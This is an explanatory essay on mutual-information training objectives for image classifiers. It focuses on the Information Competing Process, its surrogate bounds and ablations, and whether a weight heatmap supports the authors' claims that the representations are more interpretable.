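# Mutual-information objectives and the interpretability of classifier representations

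## What it means to interpret a classifier's representation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. These networks first turn the picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then pick a class from those numbers alone. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers stand for and how the decision depends on them. This is difficult because nobody assigns the numbers a meaning. They result from training, which adjusts the network until its answers are mostly right.

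Some researchers have changed the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, to try to make representations easier to read. Some of these changes add terms based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Information Competing Process for Learning Diversified Representations* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest example. Its method, the Information Competing Process (ICP), splits the representation into two parts and trains them under opposite mutual-information constraints. Hu, Ji and colleagues draw conclusions about interpretability from a picture of the classifier's weights. Judging their argument requires knowing what a weight does, what a bit of information is, and what "interpretable" could mean here.

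### From image to class probabilities

CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains 60,000 colour images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each image belongs to exactly one of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 6,000 images per class. The correct class is the label, t, so a photograph of a cat has the label "cat".

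The network passes x through a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last list before the final decision is the representation, r. One entry in it is a dimension, which many papers call a unit or a neuron. Hu and colleagues then use a single fully connected layer as the classifier. That layer is a table of weights, W, with one row per class and one column per dimension. To score class c, it multiplies every dimension by the matching weight and adds up the products:

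s_c = W_c1 r_1 + W_c2 r_2 + … + W_cd r_d

The score s_c is the logit of class c. Most networks also add a constant to each class's score, which makes no difference here. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

Here is the whole calculation for an invented network with three dimensions and three classes, on an image for which r = (2, 0, 1):

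| Class | Weight on dimension 1 | Weight on dimension 2 | Weight on dimension 3 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 88% |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| ship | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.4% |

A positive value in dimension 1 raises the logits for both cat and dog. The largest weight in the table links dimension 2 to ship, but it has no effect on this image because dimension 2 is zero. A dimension contributes its weight times its value to a decision, so its contribution changes from image to image even though the weights stay the same.

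### Entropy and mutual information

Before anyone looks at the image, its label is uncertain. Claude Shannon introduced the standard measure of that uncertainty, entropy, in his 1948 paper *Mathematical Theory of Communication*:

H(t) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible labels. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of that number. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so the label's entropy is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Latham and Roudi (2009) explain in *Mutual information* that a guesser who asks the best possible yes/no questions needs, on average, between H and H + 1 of them. With ten equally common classes, the best strategy identifies six classes in three questions each and the other four in four each, for an average of 3.4.

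Conditional entropy, H(t|r), is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once r is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(r; t) = H(t) − H(t|r)

Suppose a yes/no dimension fires for every cat and for nothing else, where cats are one of ten equally likely classes. On the tenth of images where it fires, no uncertainty about the label remains. On the rest, nine equally likely classes remain, which leaves log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 3.17 = 2.85 bits, so the dimension carries 3.32 − 2.85 = 0.47 bits about the label. This is a small share of the label's 3.32 bits, even though the dimension detects cats perfectly, because on most images it only rules out one class.

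Information does not simply add up across dimensions. Ten perfect detectors, one per class, each carry 0.47 bits alone, but together they carry 3.32 bits rather than 4.69. Their outputs overlap, since if nine are off, the tenth must be on. As Latham and Roudi point out, the amounts add up only when the variables are independent. They also note that mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it picks up every kind of statistical dependence, not just linear correlation. Because the measure is so general, a value in bits does not show what the information is about.

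Ordinary training already pushes up I(r; t), the mutual information between the representation and the label. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the cat in the table it is −log₂ 0.88, or about 0.19 bits. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the loss can never be smaller than H(t|r), so H(t) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(r; t). A ten-class network with an average loss of 0.19 bits on its training images therefore has a representation with at least 3.13 of the 3.32 bits about their labels. Methods such as ICP keep this term and add others, notably for how much the representation reveals about the input.

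### Where mutual-information objectives come from

Those extra terms draw on two older traditions with opposing aims. Ralph Linsker proposed the infomax principle in 1987 and 1988 as a possible account of how layered perceptual systems organise themselves. In *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, he states that a layer should use whichever permitted mapping gives the highest average mutual information between its input and its output, without reference to labels. When he worked out the solution for simple linear filters, the principle alone did not determine each filter's form, since many different sets of weights preserved the same amount of information. He got well-defined filters, resembling the centre-surround cells of biological vision, after making long connections noisier than short ones.

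Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from the observation that most of a signal is beside the point. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps all the words. They looked for the shortest description of the input that still preserves information about a second variable, chosen in advance as the relevant one. With the class label in that role, the method minimises

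I(r; x) − λ I(r; t)

where λ sets how much compression to give up for a bit about the label. At λ = 0 every input collapses to a single point, and as λ grows the description becomes as detailed as one likes.

Tishby and colleagues note that Shannon deliberately left questions of meaning out of information theory, and they proposed the bottleneck to bring relevance back in. But a representation can be relevant to a label without being intelligible to a person. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that when each input has exactly one correct label, a copy of the label is an optimal representation for every λ of 1 or more. Such a copy would not describe features of the input such as ears or wheels. They conclude that being optimal for the bottleneck is not enough to make a representation an interesting or useful summary of the input.

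### Three meanings of "more interpretable"

A claim that one representation is more interpretable than another can bundle together at least three properties:

- **Class separation:** each dimension supports only one class, or a few.
- **Compactness:** a few dimensions are enough to decide on a given class.
- **Nameability:** a person can say what a dimension stands for.

The three properties are independent in general, although a set of perfect detectors labelled "cat", "dog" and so on would have all of them. A classifier for four classes (cat, dog, ship and truck) can serve as an example.

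A representation can have class separation without having individually interpretable dimensions. For example, a network might have 400 binary dimensions, 100 for each of four classes, with each cat dimension firing on 60% of cats and 50% of other images. If the classifier puts weight on the cat dimensions only in the row for cat, class separation is perfect. A single cat dimension barely helps distinguish cats from other images, but if the dimensions fire independently of one another, all 100 together put the average cat about two standard deviations from the average non-cat. The images that activate any one dimension may still have nothing visible in common.

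For compactness alone, two dimensions will do:

| Class | Weight on dimension 1 | Weight on dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | +1 | +1 |
| dog | −1 | −1 |
| ship | +1 | −1 |
| truck | −1 | +1 |

If each class produces values that match its own row, the correct logit is 2 and every other logit is 0 or −2. No class needs more than two dimensions, but each dimension affects the logits of all four classes, and it is hard to name what cats share with ships but not with dogs or trucks.

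A representation whose dimensions can all be named might consist of several dozen visible attributes, such as fur, metal, and a pointed outline. Fur supports cat and dog, metal supports ship and truck, and a pointed outline supports cat (ears) and ship (bow). In small, blurry images each attribute is weak evidence, so the classifier has to add up most of them to choose a class, and a person could understand every dimension but still be unable to follow the sum.

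Researchers on disentanglement, who try to give each underlying factor in the data its own place in the representation, have made a similar division. Eastwood and Williams proposed three criteria in 2018, which *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) summarises. Disentanglement, in the narrow sense, means that each dimension captures at most one factor. Completeness means that each factor appears in only one dimension, and informativeness is how much information the representation holds about the factors. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, independently proposed nearly the same criteria, which they called modularity, compactness and explicitness (whether a simple rule can recover the factor), and drew small example codes that have one property but lack another. The division is still used, for instance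 in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025). None of these criteria covers nameability, which depends on a human reader.

Disentanglement metrics are defined over factors, such as an object's size or orientation, whereas the claims about classifiers concern classes. One can apply the metrics to classes by treating "is it a cat?", "is it a dog?" and so on as ten yes/no factors, though the fit is imperfect. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) notes that all the metrics it reviews assume independent factors, and ten mutually exclusive classes are not independent. In practice the dependence has little effect. The perfect cat detector carries 0.47 bits about "is it a cat?" and only 0.016 bits about "is it a dog?". Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score compares a dimension's information about its best factor with its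 information about all the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cat detector scores 0.999, and a dimension that fires on five of the ten classes scores 0.

Researchers disagree about whether all of these properties are necessary. Ridgeway and Mozer accept that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret, but they don't require it. For example, a single number for an object's orientation jumps from 360 back to 0 degrees, whereas two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle, keep similar orientations close together. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) take nearly the opposite view for classifiers. They argue that a person can understand a decision only if it uses very few features and each is interpretable. Their model uses 5 of 50 features for each class and keeps 97 to 100% of the accuracy of a baseline with 2,048 features. The average feature is therefore shared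 by a tenth of the classes, or ten classes in a hundred-class problem, so a network built to be interpretable can score badly on class separation, the property that a picture of separated weights displays.

Improving one property can also worsen another in trained networks. Ridgeway and Mozer tested the β-VAE, an image-generating model, on pictures of video-game characters. Its objective penalises the information its code keeps about the input. As they raised the penalty, modularity went up and explicitness went down. The β-VAE learns without labels, so the result does not apply directly to classifiers, but it is a reason to ask which property an information constraint has improved before calling the representation more interpretable.

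### From objective to interpretability

The ICP objective contains mutual-information terms, and training on them is supposed to make different dimensions of the representation serve different classes. A heatmap of the classifier's weights is supposed to show this division. In the argument for ICP, the visible division counts as a gain in interpretability, that is, in what people can understand.

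Each of these steps could fail while the others hold. A network cannot directly compute most of the mutual informations in the formula, so training uses computable surrogates, which may change differently from the quantities they replace. Even if the information changes as intended, a representation in which every dimension serves every class may satisfy the objective equally well. The weights record how the classifier combines dimensions, but a dimension with a large weight need not carry much information about the class. Even if the separation is real, it may resemble that of the four-hundred-dimension network above, where each dimension serves a single class but nobody can say what any dimension responds to.

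## How the Information Competing Process trains a split representation

Hu and colleagues designed ICP to address what they saw as a weakness of earlier methods, which each applied only one kind of information constraint. Infomax methods only preserve information about the input, and bottleneck methods only compress it. ICP does both at once by splitting its representation into two parts. Training lowers the amount of information about the image in the compressed part, z, and raises it in the enriched part, y.

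### The objective

The full objective has six terms:

max [ I(r,t) + αI(y,x) − βI(z,x) + I(z,t) + I(y,t) − γI(z,y) ]

The experimenter chooses the positive multipliers α, β and γ. I(r,t) is the information that the two parts together carry about the label, which classifiers are ordinarily trained to increase. The terms αI(y,x) and −βI(z,x) make the parts different by increasing the information y carries about the input x and reducing the information z carries about it.

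Hu and colleagues call the other three terms "competition". I(z,t) and I(y,t) train each part to predict the class without the other, so that the prediction doesn't depend on only one part. The penalty −γI(z,y) discourages the parts from carrying the same information. It conflicts with the two label terms, because two parts that both identify the class must share at least the information about the class.

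The I(r,t) term trains the classifier that combines the two parts. It may otherwise seem redundant, since r contains both parts and so carries at least as much information about the label as either one. The meta-reviewer of Hu and colleagues' submission to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, agreed that raising I(z,t) and I(y,t) is enough to raise I(r,t), but considered the term redundant rather than harmful and recommended publication.

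### What training computes instead

ICP trains on a computable surrogate for each of the six terms. To reliably decrease a quantity, training needs a surrogate that is an upper bound, because the true value then stays below the surrogate, and to increase one it needs a lower bound.

| Term | Direction | Surrogate | Relation to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(r,t), I(z,t), I(y,t) | up | cross-entropy loss of a classifier | lower bound |
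| I(z,x) | down | divergence from a standard Gaussian | upper bound |
| I(y,x) | up | score of a discriminator on true and shuffled pairs | not itself a bound in the 2019 derivation; a 2025 proof converts it into a lower bound |
| I(z,y) | down | score of an adversarial predictor | no upper bound |

### The label terms and ordinary training

ICP trains three classifiers: one on z, one on y and one on both. Each minimises cross-entropy loss and so maximises the lower bound on label information that the previous section described for ordinary training.

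Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy*, proved that when classes are equally common, the lowest achievable cross-entropy equals the logarithm of the number of classes minus the mutual information between input and label. On artificial data from five overlapping Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions, they estimated 2.2 bits of mutual information from a trained classifier's loss, close to the reference value of 2.3 bits calculated from the known distributions. When some classes are more common than others, the equality requires a corrected softmax that weights each class by its frequency. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have balanced classes, so they don't need this correction.

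Training any classifier well maximises the mutual information between its representation and the label, but not all of these representations are interpretable. Any claim that ICP makes representations more interpretable must therefore rest on the five terms it adds.

### Compressing z

The penalty on I(z,x) comes from the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi, Fischer and colleagues developed in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) to make Tishby's bottleneck usable with deep networks. VIB adds noise by having the network compute a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of z, instead of one fixed value, and draw the value at random from the Gaussian distribution they define. The more the distributions for different images overlap, the less information z carries about which image produced it.

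The exact mutual information is the average divergence between an image's own distribution, P(z|x), and the distribution of z over all images, P(z). The measure here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. P(z) is too hard to calculate, so VIB substitutes a fixed distribution Q(z), usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The substitution has a known cost:

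average KL[P(z|x) ‖ Q(z)] = I(z,x) + KL[P(z) ‖ Q(z)]

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(z,x). For one dimension, it comes to ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 contributes 3.3 bits. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image is pure noise and contributes zero bits.

The bound can be loose. If a dimension has μ = 3 and σ = 1 for every image, it contains no information about the image, yet its penalty is 6.5 bits. Training can remove this penalty by moving the mean to 0, while the mutual information stays at zero. The penalty can therefore fall without z losing information, although a low penalty does guarantee that z contains little information about the image.

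Alemi and colleagues tested VIB on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a 256-dimensional representation and a single linear layer as the classifier. The error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. As they raised β, the error rate stayed low until the representation held less than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits about the image, too little to distinguish ten classes, and then rose sharply. The best results came when the upper bound on this information was roughly 10 to 100 bits. The most accurate setting therefore allowed several times more information than the label contains, and the penalty did not determine what the extra information was about. Alemi and colleagues presented VIB as a way to improve generalisation and resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

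### Enriching y

I(y,x) is the KL divergence between two distributions of pairs. In one, each y is paired with the image x that produced it. In the other, y and x are paired at random. Hu and colleagues found it hard to derive a usable lower bound on I(y,x), and they note that maximising a KL divergence is unstable because it can grow without limit. They instead maximise the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed 1 bit.

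To estimate the JS divergence, the Information Competing Process trains a second network, the discriminator D. For each batch of images, it shuffles the y vectors to make mismatched pairs, and D learns to output the probability that a pair is genuine. D's score is the average of log D over genuine pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over shuffled ones. When D can't distinguish the two kinds of pair and outputs 1/2 for each, its cross-entropy loss is 1 bit per pair. If D is optimal, the JS divergence is 1 bit minus this loss, and a weaker D gives an underestimate.

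The method follows Deep InfoMax, which Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) designed for learning without labels in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*. They argued that raising mutual information does not require knowing its exact value, and they found the JS version more stable than a direct bound on the KL divergence. At the time, the evidence that raising the JS divergence would also raise mutual information was mostly empirical. In *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025) derived a strictly increasing function that turns the JS divergence into a lower bound on mutual information, and proved that it is the best possible bound of this kind. A better discriminator score therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for I(y,x), which gives ICP's enrichment term stronger theoretical support than it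 had in 2019.

However, we can infer little from this guarantee about how much information y will hold. Suppose y only copies the class label, and there are ten equally common classes. A shuffled pair then has the wrong class nine times out of ten, and the best discriminator has a loss of 0.24 bits. The JS divergence is 0.76 bits, about three-quarters of its maximum, while the mutual information is 3.32 bits. If y instead identified each of 50,000 training images, the mutual information would be 15.6 bits, but the JS divergence would rise only to just under 1 bit. The surrogate therefore gives a large reward for class information and a small one for the remaining 12 bits of detail, unless the experimenter makes α very large.

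ICP's I(y,x) term, which measures information about the whole image, also doesn't favour useful detail. Hjelm and colleagues found that maximising whole-image information was often insufficient for learning useful representations, since an encoder can use its capacity to represent noise in individual pixels. They got representations better suited to classification by maximising the average information about small patches of the image, which favours content that many patches share.

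### Keeping z and y apart

For the last term, Hu and colleagues adapt predictability minimisation, a method Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992. A network H learns to predict y from z and z from y, while the layers that produce z and y learn to make those predictions fail. If H is a capable predictor and still fails, z and y should share little information.

However, H can fail to predict one part from the other even when z and y are dependent. If each part has one dimension and the pairs (z, y) lie evenly around a circle centred on the origin, each value of z has two possible values of y, equally far above and below zero. A predictor that minimises squared error does best by always answering 0, and the same is true when predicting z from y. H therefore fails completely, even though z determines y up to its sign. A predictor that outputs a full probability distribution could detect the dependence,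 but its score would at best give a lower bound on I(z,y), and reducing that bound does not guarantee that I(z,y) falls.

*CLUB* (2020), which appeared a year after ICP, proposed a surrogate for mutual information that is designed to be minimised. It is the predictor's average log-probability on genuine pairs minus its average on shuffled ones. If the predictor has learned the true conditional distribution, this difference is an upper bound on the mutual information. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios* (2025) describes the procedure for a recommendation system. The procedure alternates between training the predictor so that the bound will hold and freezing the predictor while reducing the bound.

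The bound can fail without the condition on the predictor. An appendix to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which concerns the models that score a language model's answers during training, wrongly states that the bound holds for any predictor. A predictor that ignores its input gives the same average on genuine and shuffled pairs, so the supposed upper bound is zero even when one variable fully determines the other.

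### The training loop

Training alternates between the auxiliary networks, D and H, and the classifier itself. For each batch of images, it goes through these steps:

1. The network computes z and y for every image, drawing random values from the Gaussians it has calculated.
2. D trains on genuine and shuffled pairs of y and x, and H trains to predict each part from the other.
3. With D and H held fixed, the three classifiers and the layers that produce z and y take one step to reduce a combined loss.

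The combined loss is

L = CE(r) + CE(z) + CE(y) + β · KL penalty − α · discriminator score + γ · predictor score

where CE is a classifier's cross-entropy loss, and a higher predictor score means better prediction. Random draws would normally block gradient-based training, so Hu and colleagues use the reparameterisation trick, which writes each draw as μ + σε, with ε a random number from a standard Gaussian. Gradients can then pass through μ and σ.

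A fall in the loss L does not prove that the original six-term objective has risen, because L mixes upper bounds, lower bounds and a quantity that is neither. The surrogates also depend on how well D and H are fitted to a representation that changes at every step, so a low predictor score may mean only that H is poorly trained.

### The comparison models

Hu and colleagues tested ICP with four network designs: VGG16, GoogLeNet, ResNet20 and DenseNet40. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 finer classes. The baseline for each design is the original network with ordinary training. The other comparison models leave out parts of ICP:

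- VIB has only a compressed representation and maximises I(z,t) − βI(z,x).
- DIM* has only an enriched one and maximises I(y,t) + αI(y,x). It is the whole-image version of Deep InfoMax with a label term added, so it lacks the patch-based objective that Hjelm and colleagues found better for classification.
- VIB×2 and DIM*×2 are the same two methods with as many dimensions as ICP, to check whether size alone explains the results.
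- ICP-ALL has both parts but maximises only I(r,t). It amounts to ordinary training of a larger network.
- ICP-COM adds αI(y,x) and −βI(z,x) to ICP-ALL, but leaves out the three competition terms.

These are the error rates on the CIFAR-10 test set, in per cent:

| Network design | Baseline | VIB | DIM* | VIB×2 | DIM*×2 | ICP-ALL | ICP-COM | ICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.67 | 6.81 | 6.54 | 6.86 | 7.24 | 6.97 | 6.59 | 6.10 |
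| GoogLeNet | 4.92 | 5.09 | 4.65 | 4.88 | 4.95 | 4.76 | 4.67 | 4.26 |
| ResNet20 | 7.63 | 6.95 | 7.61 | 6.85 | 7.46 | 6.47 | 7.33 | 6.01 |
| DenseNet40 | 5.83 | 5.72 | 6.15 | 6.36 | 5.60 | 6.13 | 5.63 | 4.99 |

ICP has the lowest error rate in every row. With VGG16, enlarging the network without further constraints raised the error rate from the baseline's 6.67% to 6.97%, whereas full ICP lowered it to 6.10%. On a test set of 10,000 images, full ICP classifies 57 more images correctly than the baseline.

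ICP also had the lowest error rate with all four designs on CIFAR-100, where its gains over the baseline were larger, ranging from 1.87 percentage points with VGG16 to 3.78 with ResNet20. With ResNet20, however, ICP-ALL, which uses the larger network without the added terms, had an error rate of 28.35%, compared with 28.13% for ICP and 31.91% for the baseline. Nearly all of the ResNet20 gain was therefore achieved without the added terms. With the other three designs, ICP-ALL did about as well as the baseline, so network size cannot explain the gains there.

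Hu and colleagues give one figure per model, without a spread over repeated runs. Panousis, Antoniadis and Chatzis (2022) give some indication of the spread in *Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations*, which combines the ICP objective with a different type of unit. Over five runs with different random seeds, their error rates had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.10 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 to 0.14 on CIFAR-100. If the original ICP varies about as much, its lead over the baseline is too large to be explained by the choice of seed. However, Panousis and colleagues list the same figures as Hu and colleagues for the baseline and the other comparison models, so their tables do not independently replicate the ranking.

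It is harder to tell which added term produced the improvement. Hu and colleagues attribute ICP-ALL's results to overfitting and ICP-COM's to one part dominating the other. But ICP-COM drops three terms, I(z,t), I(y,t) and −γI(z,y). The comparisons don't include a network that drops only the independence penalty and keeps the two extra label terms, so they don't show whether independence matters. Most of the benefit may come from giving each part its own classifier.

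### Accuracy is not interpretability

Hu and colleagues present their interpretability analysis partly as an explanation of these results, and their evidence is a heatmap of the classifier's weights. The error rates can't replace that evidence because they depend only on which class the network chooses for each image, and two networks can make all the same choices while computing them in quite different ways.

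Accuracy can rise with no change in how readable the dimensions are. In the four-hundred-dimension network from the previous section, each dimension was only slightly more active for its own class. Doubling the number of such dimensions would make the network more accurate by combining more weak evidence, but each dimension would be as hard to name as before, and a person would have twice as many to inspect. Conversely, limiting the *Take 5* models to few features per class reduced accuracy by as much as 3% relative to the baseline.

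The accuracy results support the narrower claim that the full set of ICP terms changes what the network learns in a way that helps it classify new images. The improvement could come from the two parts taking on different roles, but it could also come from the added noise and extra classifiers acting as regularisation (constraints that reduce overfitting).

### Related objectives in 2025 and 2026

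Researchers still train classifiers on mutual-information objectives, mostly for reasons other than interpretability. For example, *Normalized Conditional Mutual Information Surrogate Loss for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Ye, Chi and colleagues, 2026) replaces cross-entropy with a loss that turns an image's features into a probability distribution and measures how far it is from the average distribution for the image's class. The mean of these distances is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the output reveals about the image beyond its class. The loss divides this by a measure of how far apart the classes are, so minimising the ratio produces tight, well-separated clusters.

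The new loss raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 76.24% to 79.01% on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs, and that of ResNet-18 from 75.44% to 76.94% on CIFAR-100. Ye and colleagues recommend it because it improves accuracy and takes about as much computation to train with as cross-entropy. They do not claim that it makes representations more interpretable. Tight clusters would not establish that, since they show only where whole images lie relative to one another, not what any single dimension stands for.

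Dorent and colleagues likewise used their bound in an information bottleneck for MNIST and judged it by performance. The resulting network reached 98.8% test accuracy, compared with 97.6% for VIB. Under the strongest adversarial attack they tried, it kept at least 86% accuracy, while VIB fell below 5%. They also measured how well the network recognised inputs unlike its training data, but they did not measure whether people could understand the dimensions of its representation.

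Other papers in this literature discuss interpretability in different senses. Qin and colleagues described their 2019 result as a route to more interpretable classifiers because it let them estimate how much each region of an image contributes to the information about a class. Their method highlights the regions that contain the evidence, and they tested it by how well it located objects. It doesn't require any dimension of the representation to belong to one class. *CLUB* is closer to the reasoning behind ICP, since it names interpretable machine learning as a promising future application of reducing the dependence between parts of a model.

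## What the weight heatmap shows and how it was read

Hu and colleagues base their discussion of interpretability on one figure with two panels, both for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Each panel is a grid with one row per class and one column per dimension of the representation, and darker cells mean higher values. One panel shows ICP-ALL, the enlarged network with ordinary training, and the other shows full ICP.

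Green boxes mark the regions that the paper discusses. In the ICP-ALL panel, the paper interprets one box as marking cells where classification relies on both parts of the representation, and two more as marking cells where it relies mainly on one part. The paper calls this dependence "fused". In the ICP panel, it reports that the dependence separates into two parts, where a few dimensions are enough for classification on the left and many are necessary on the right. It attributes this to the information constraints, which, according to the paper, give the compressed part general information about the input and the enriched part more specific information.

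They describe a separation between z and y, and do not claim that individual dimensions separate the classes. Their claim is closer to compactness, since it concerns how many dimensions a decision needs. Testing for class separation requires a different test, though it is easy to read the figure as evidence for both claims because it has a row for every class.

### Why the reading is plausible

The pattern that Hu and colleagues report is what the objective should produce. A dimension of z is penalized when its distribution varies from image to image. If its benefit to classification doesn't outweigh that penalty, training should turn it into pure noise. The classifier should then give it a weight near zero, because any other weight would only add noise to the logits. The compressed part should therefore end up with a few dark columns and many pale ones. The enriched part has no such penalty,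 and its discriminator score rises when y identifies the image, which is easier when y uses many dimensions. ICP-ALL also has two parts but neither of these pressures, so a difference between the panels is unlikely to come from size alone.

Weights are also unusually direct evidence, because the classifier itself uses them. If a weight is exactly zero, the dimension cannot affect that class's logit on any image. Pale cells in z are almost as informative, since the penalty discourages large values there and a small weight on a moderate value contributes little. Nothing in the objective fixes the size of the values in y, so a dimension of y with small weights could still contribute a lot if its values are large.

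Even on this reading, the weights cannot show that dimensions are "sufficient" or "necessary". Those are claims about what the network would predict without the other dimensions, so testing them requires removing those dimensions.

### A correlation heatmap made of weights

The NeurIPS version of the paper describes the plotted quantity in two ways. Hu and colleagues label both panels "correlation heatmap", and the caption refers to the correlation between classes and dimensions, but the text says the plot shows the normalised absolute value of the classifier's weights. A weight is not a correlation, so the two descriptions cannot both be literally right, and the one in the text is more specific.

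The published version does not explain how the weights were normalised. In the fuller caption of a preprint version, Hu and colleagues define the values as absolute weights "normalized by rows". The rows are classes, so they rescaled each class's weights separately. The caption doesn't specify whether they divided by the row's sum, its largest value or something else.

Row normalisation doesn't affect comparisons between dimensions within one class, but it can distort comparisons between classes within one dimension. Suppose cat has absolute weights of 10 and 10 on two dimensions, and dog has 0 and 1. The weight on dimension 2 is ten times larger for cat than for dog. Dividing each row by its sum changes the weights on dimension 2 to 0.5 for cat and 1 for dog, so the dimension appears to favour dog. Dividing each row by its largest value gives 1 for both. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally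 common and their rows may well have similar totals, in which case the distortion would be small, but Hu and colleagues don't report the totals.

### Weight, correlation and contribution

The cells of such a heatmap could reasonably show any of three quantities. The absolute weight, |W_cj|, is how much the logit of class c changes when dimension j changes by one unit. The correlation between dimension j and class c doesn't involve the classifier. It is calculated over many images, between the dimension's value and a variable that is 1 for images of the class and 0 for all others. The contribution, W_cj r_j, is the weight times the dimension's value, and can be averaged over the images of a class.

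An invented classifier with three dimensions and two classes shows how far these can diverge. Its data are two images of cats and two of dogs:

| Dimension | Values on the cats | Values on the dogs | Weight for cat | Correlation with cat | Average contribution to cat's logit, on cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 3 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 1 | 0.00 | 4.0 |

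The weights for dog are 0, 0 and 1, and the classifier gets all four images right. Weight, correlation and contribution each rank a different dimension first. A weight heatmap would make dimension 2 the darkest for cat, although that dimension's value is zero on one of the two cats. Dimension 1 distinguishes cats from dogs perfectly and has the highest correlation. Dimension 3 makes the largest contribution to the cat logit, but it adds the same amount to the dog logit and so has no effect on the choice. Contributions are therefore only informative when compared across classes.

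Taking absolute values also discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The classifier from the first section with two dimensions and four classes had only weights of +1 and −1, so its heatmap would be a single colour, even though the pattern of signs determines every decision. *InfoDisent* (2024), which describes another image classifier built around an information bottleneck, avoids the problem by allowing only positive weights in the final layer. The sign of a feature's value then always matches the sign of its contribution.

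Other researchers look for class-specific dimensions in the representation's activity. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) identifies dimensions that are active only for certain handwritten digits and examines what each one changes in the image. One dimension moves the point where the strokes of a 4 or a 9 meet, and another changes the size of the lower loop in 3, 5 and 8. Seeing these changes lets a person name what a dimension represents, which isn't possible from a dark cell in a weight heatmap.

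### What the comparison can establish

The ICP-ALL panel is a sensible control for size, but the two networks differ in all five of the terms that ICP adds, so any of those terms could explain a difference between the panels. Compression alone might produce a few dark columns, in which case a heatmap of VIB, which has only a compressed representation, would show them too. A DIM* heatmap would show whether enrichment alone spreads the weights over many dimensions. ICP-COM has both constraints but no competition terms, so its heatmap could help show whether competition matters.

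Hu and colleagues trained all these networks for their accuracy tables but published heatmaps for only two. The meta-reviewer of their NeurIPS submission noted that most reviewers had asked about ablation studies, and considered ICP-ALL and ICP-COM the most important ones. That judgment is fair for accuracy, but the interpretability figure includes only one of these two ablations.

The figure also covers one of four network designs and one of two datasets, with a single training run per panel. Two runs of the same method can reach nearly the same accuracy with different weights, so a reader can't tell how much of the contrast would reappear with a new random seed. Panousis and colleagues ran their version of ICP five times, but the spread they report is for error rates, not weights. They also let the network learn which of its components were useful, and removed 40.4% of the components from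 VGG16 on CIFAR-10 while keeping the error rate at 6.01%. This suggests that a network trained on the ICP objective can do without many components. But the percentage is for the whole network, so it doesn't show whether z needs fewer dimensions than y.

Finally, Hu and colleagues give no number for the separation in the classifier. They do give one for a different task, in which ICP learns to reconstruct images without class labels. There they use the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more one dimension reveals about a factor, such as an object's rotation, than the next most informative dimension does. It runs from 0 to 1:

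| Method | MIG on 2D shapes | MIG on 3D faces |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| ICP-ALL | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| ICP-COM | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| ICP | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Full ICP scores highest on both datasets, which is better evidence for disentanglement than the heatmap is. In the intermediate model, adding the two opposite constraints without competition lowered the score on shapes from 0.33 to 0.20 but raised it on faces from 0.26 to 0.57. Comparing only ICP-ALL and ICP would not have shown this difference. The scores can't replace a measurement on the classifier, though, because the task has no class labels and the factors are properties such as position and lighting.

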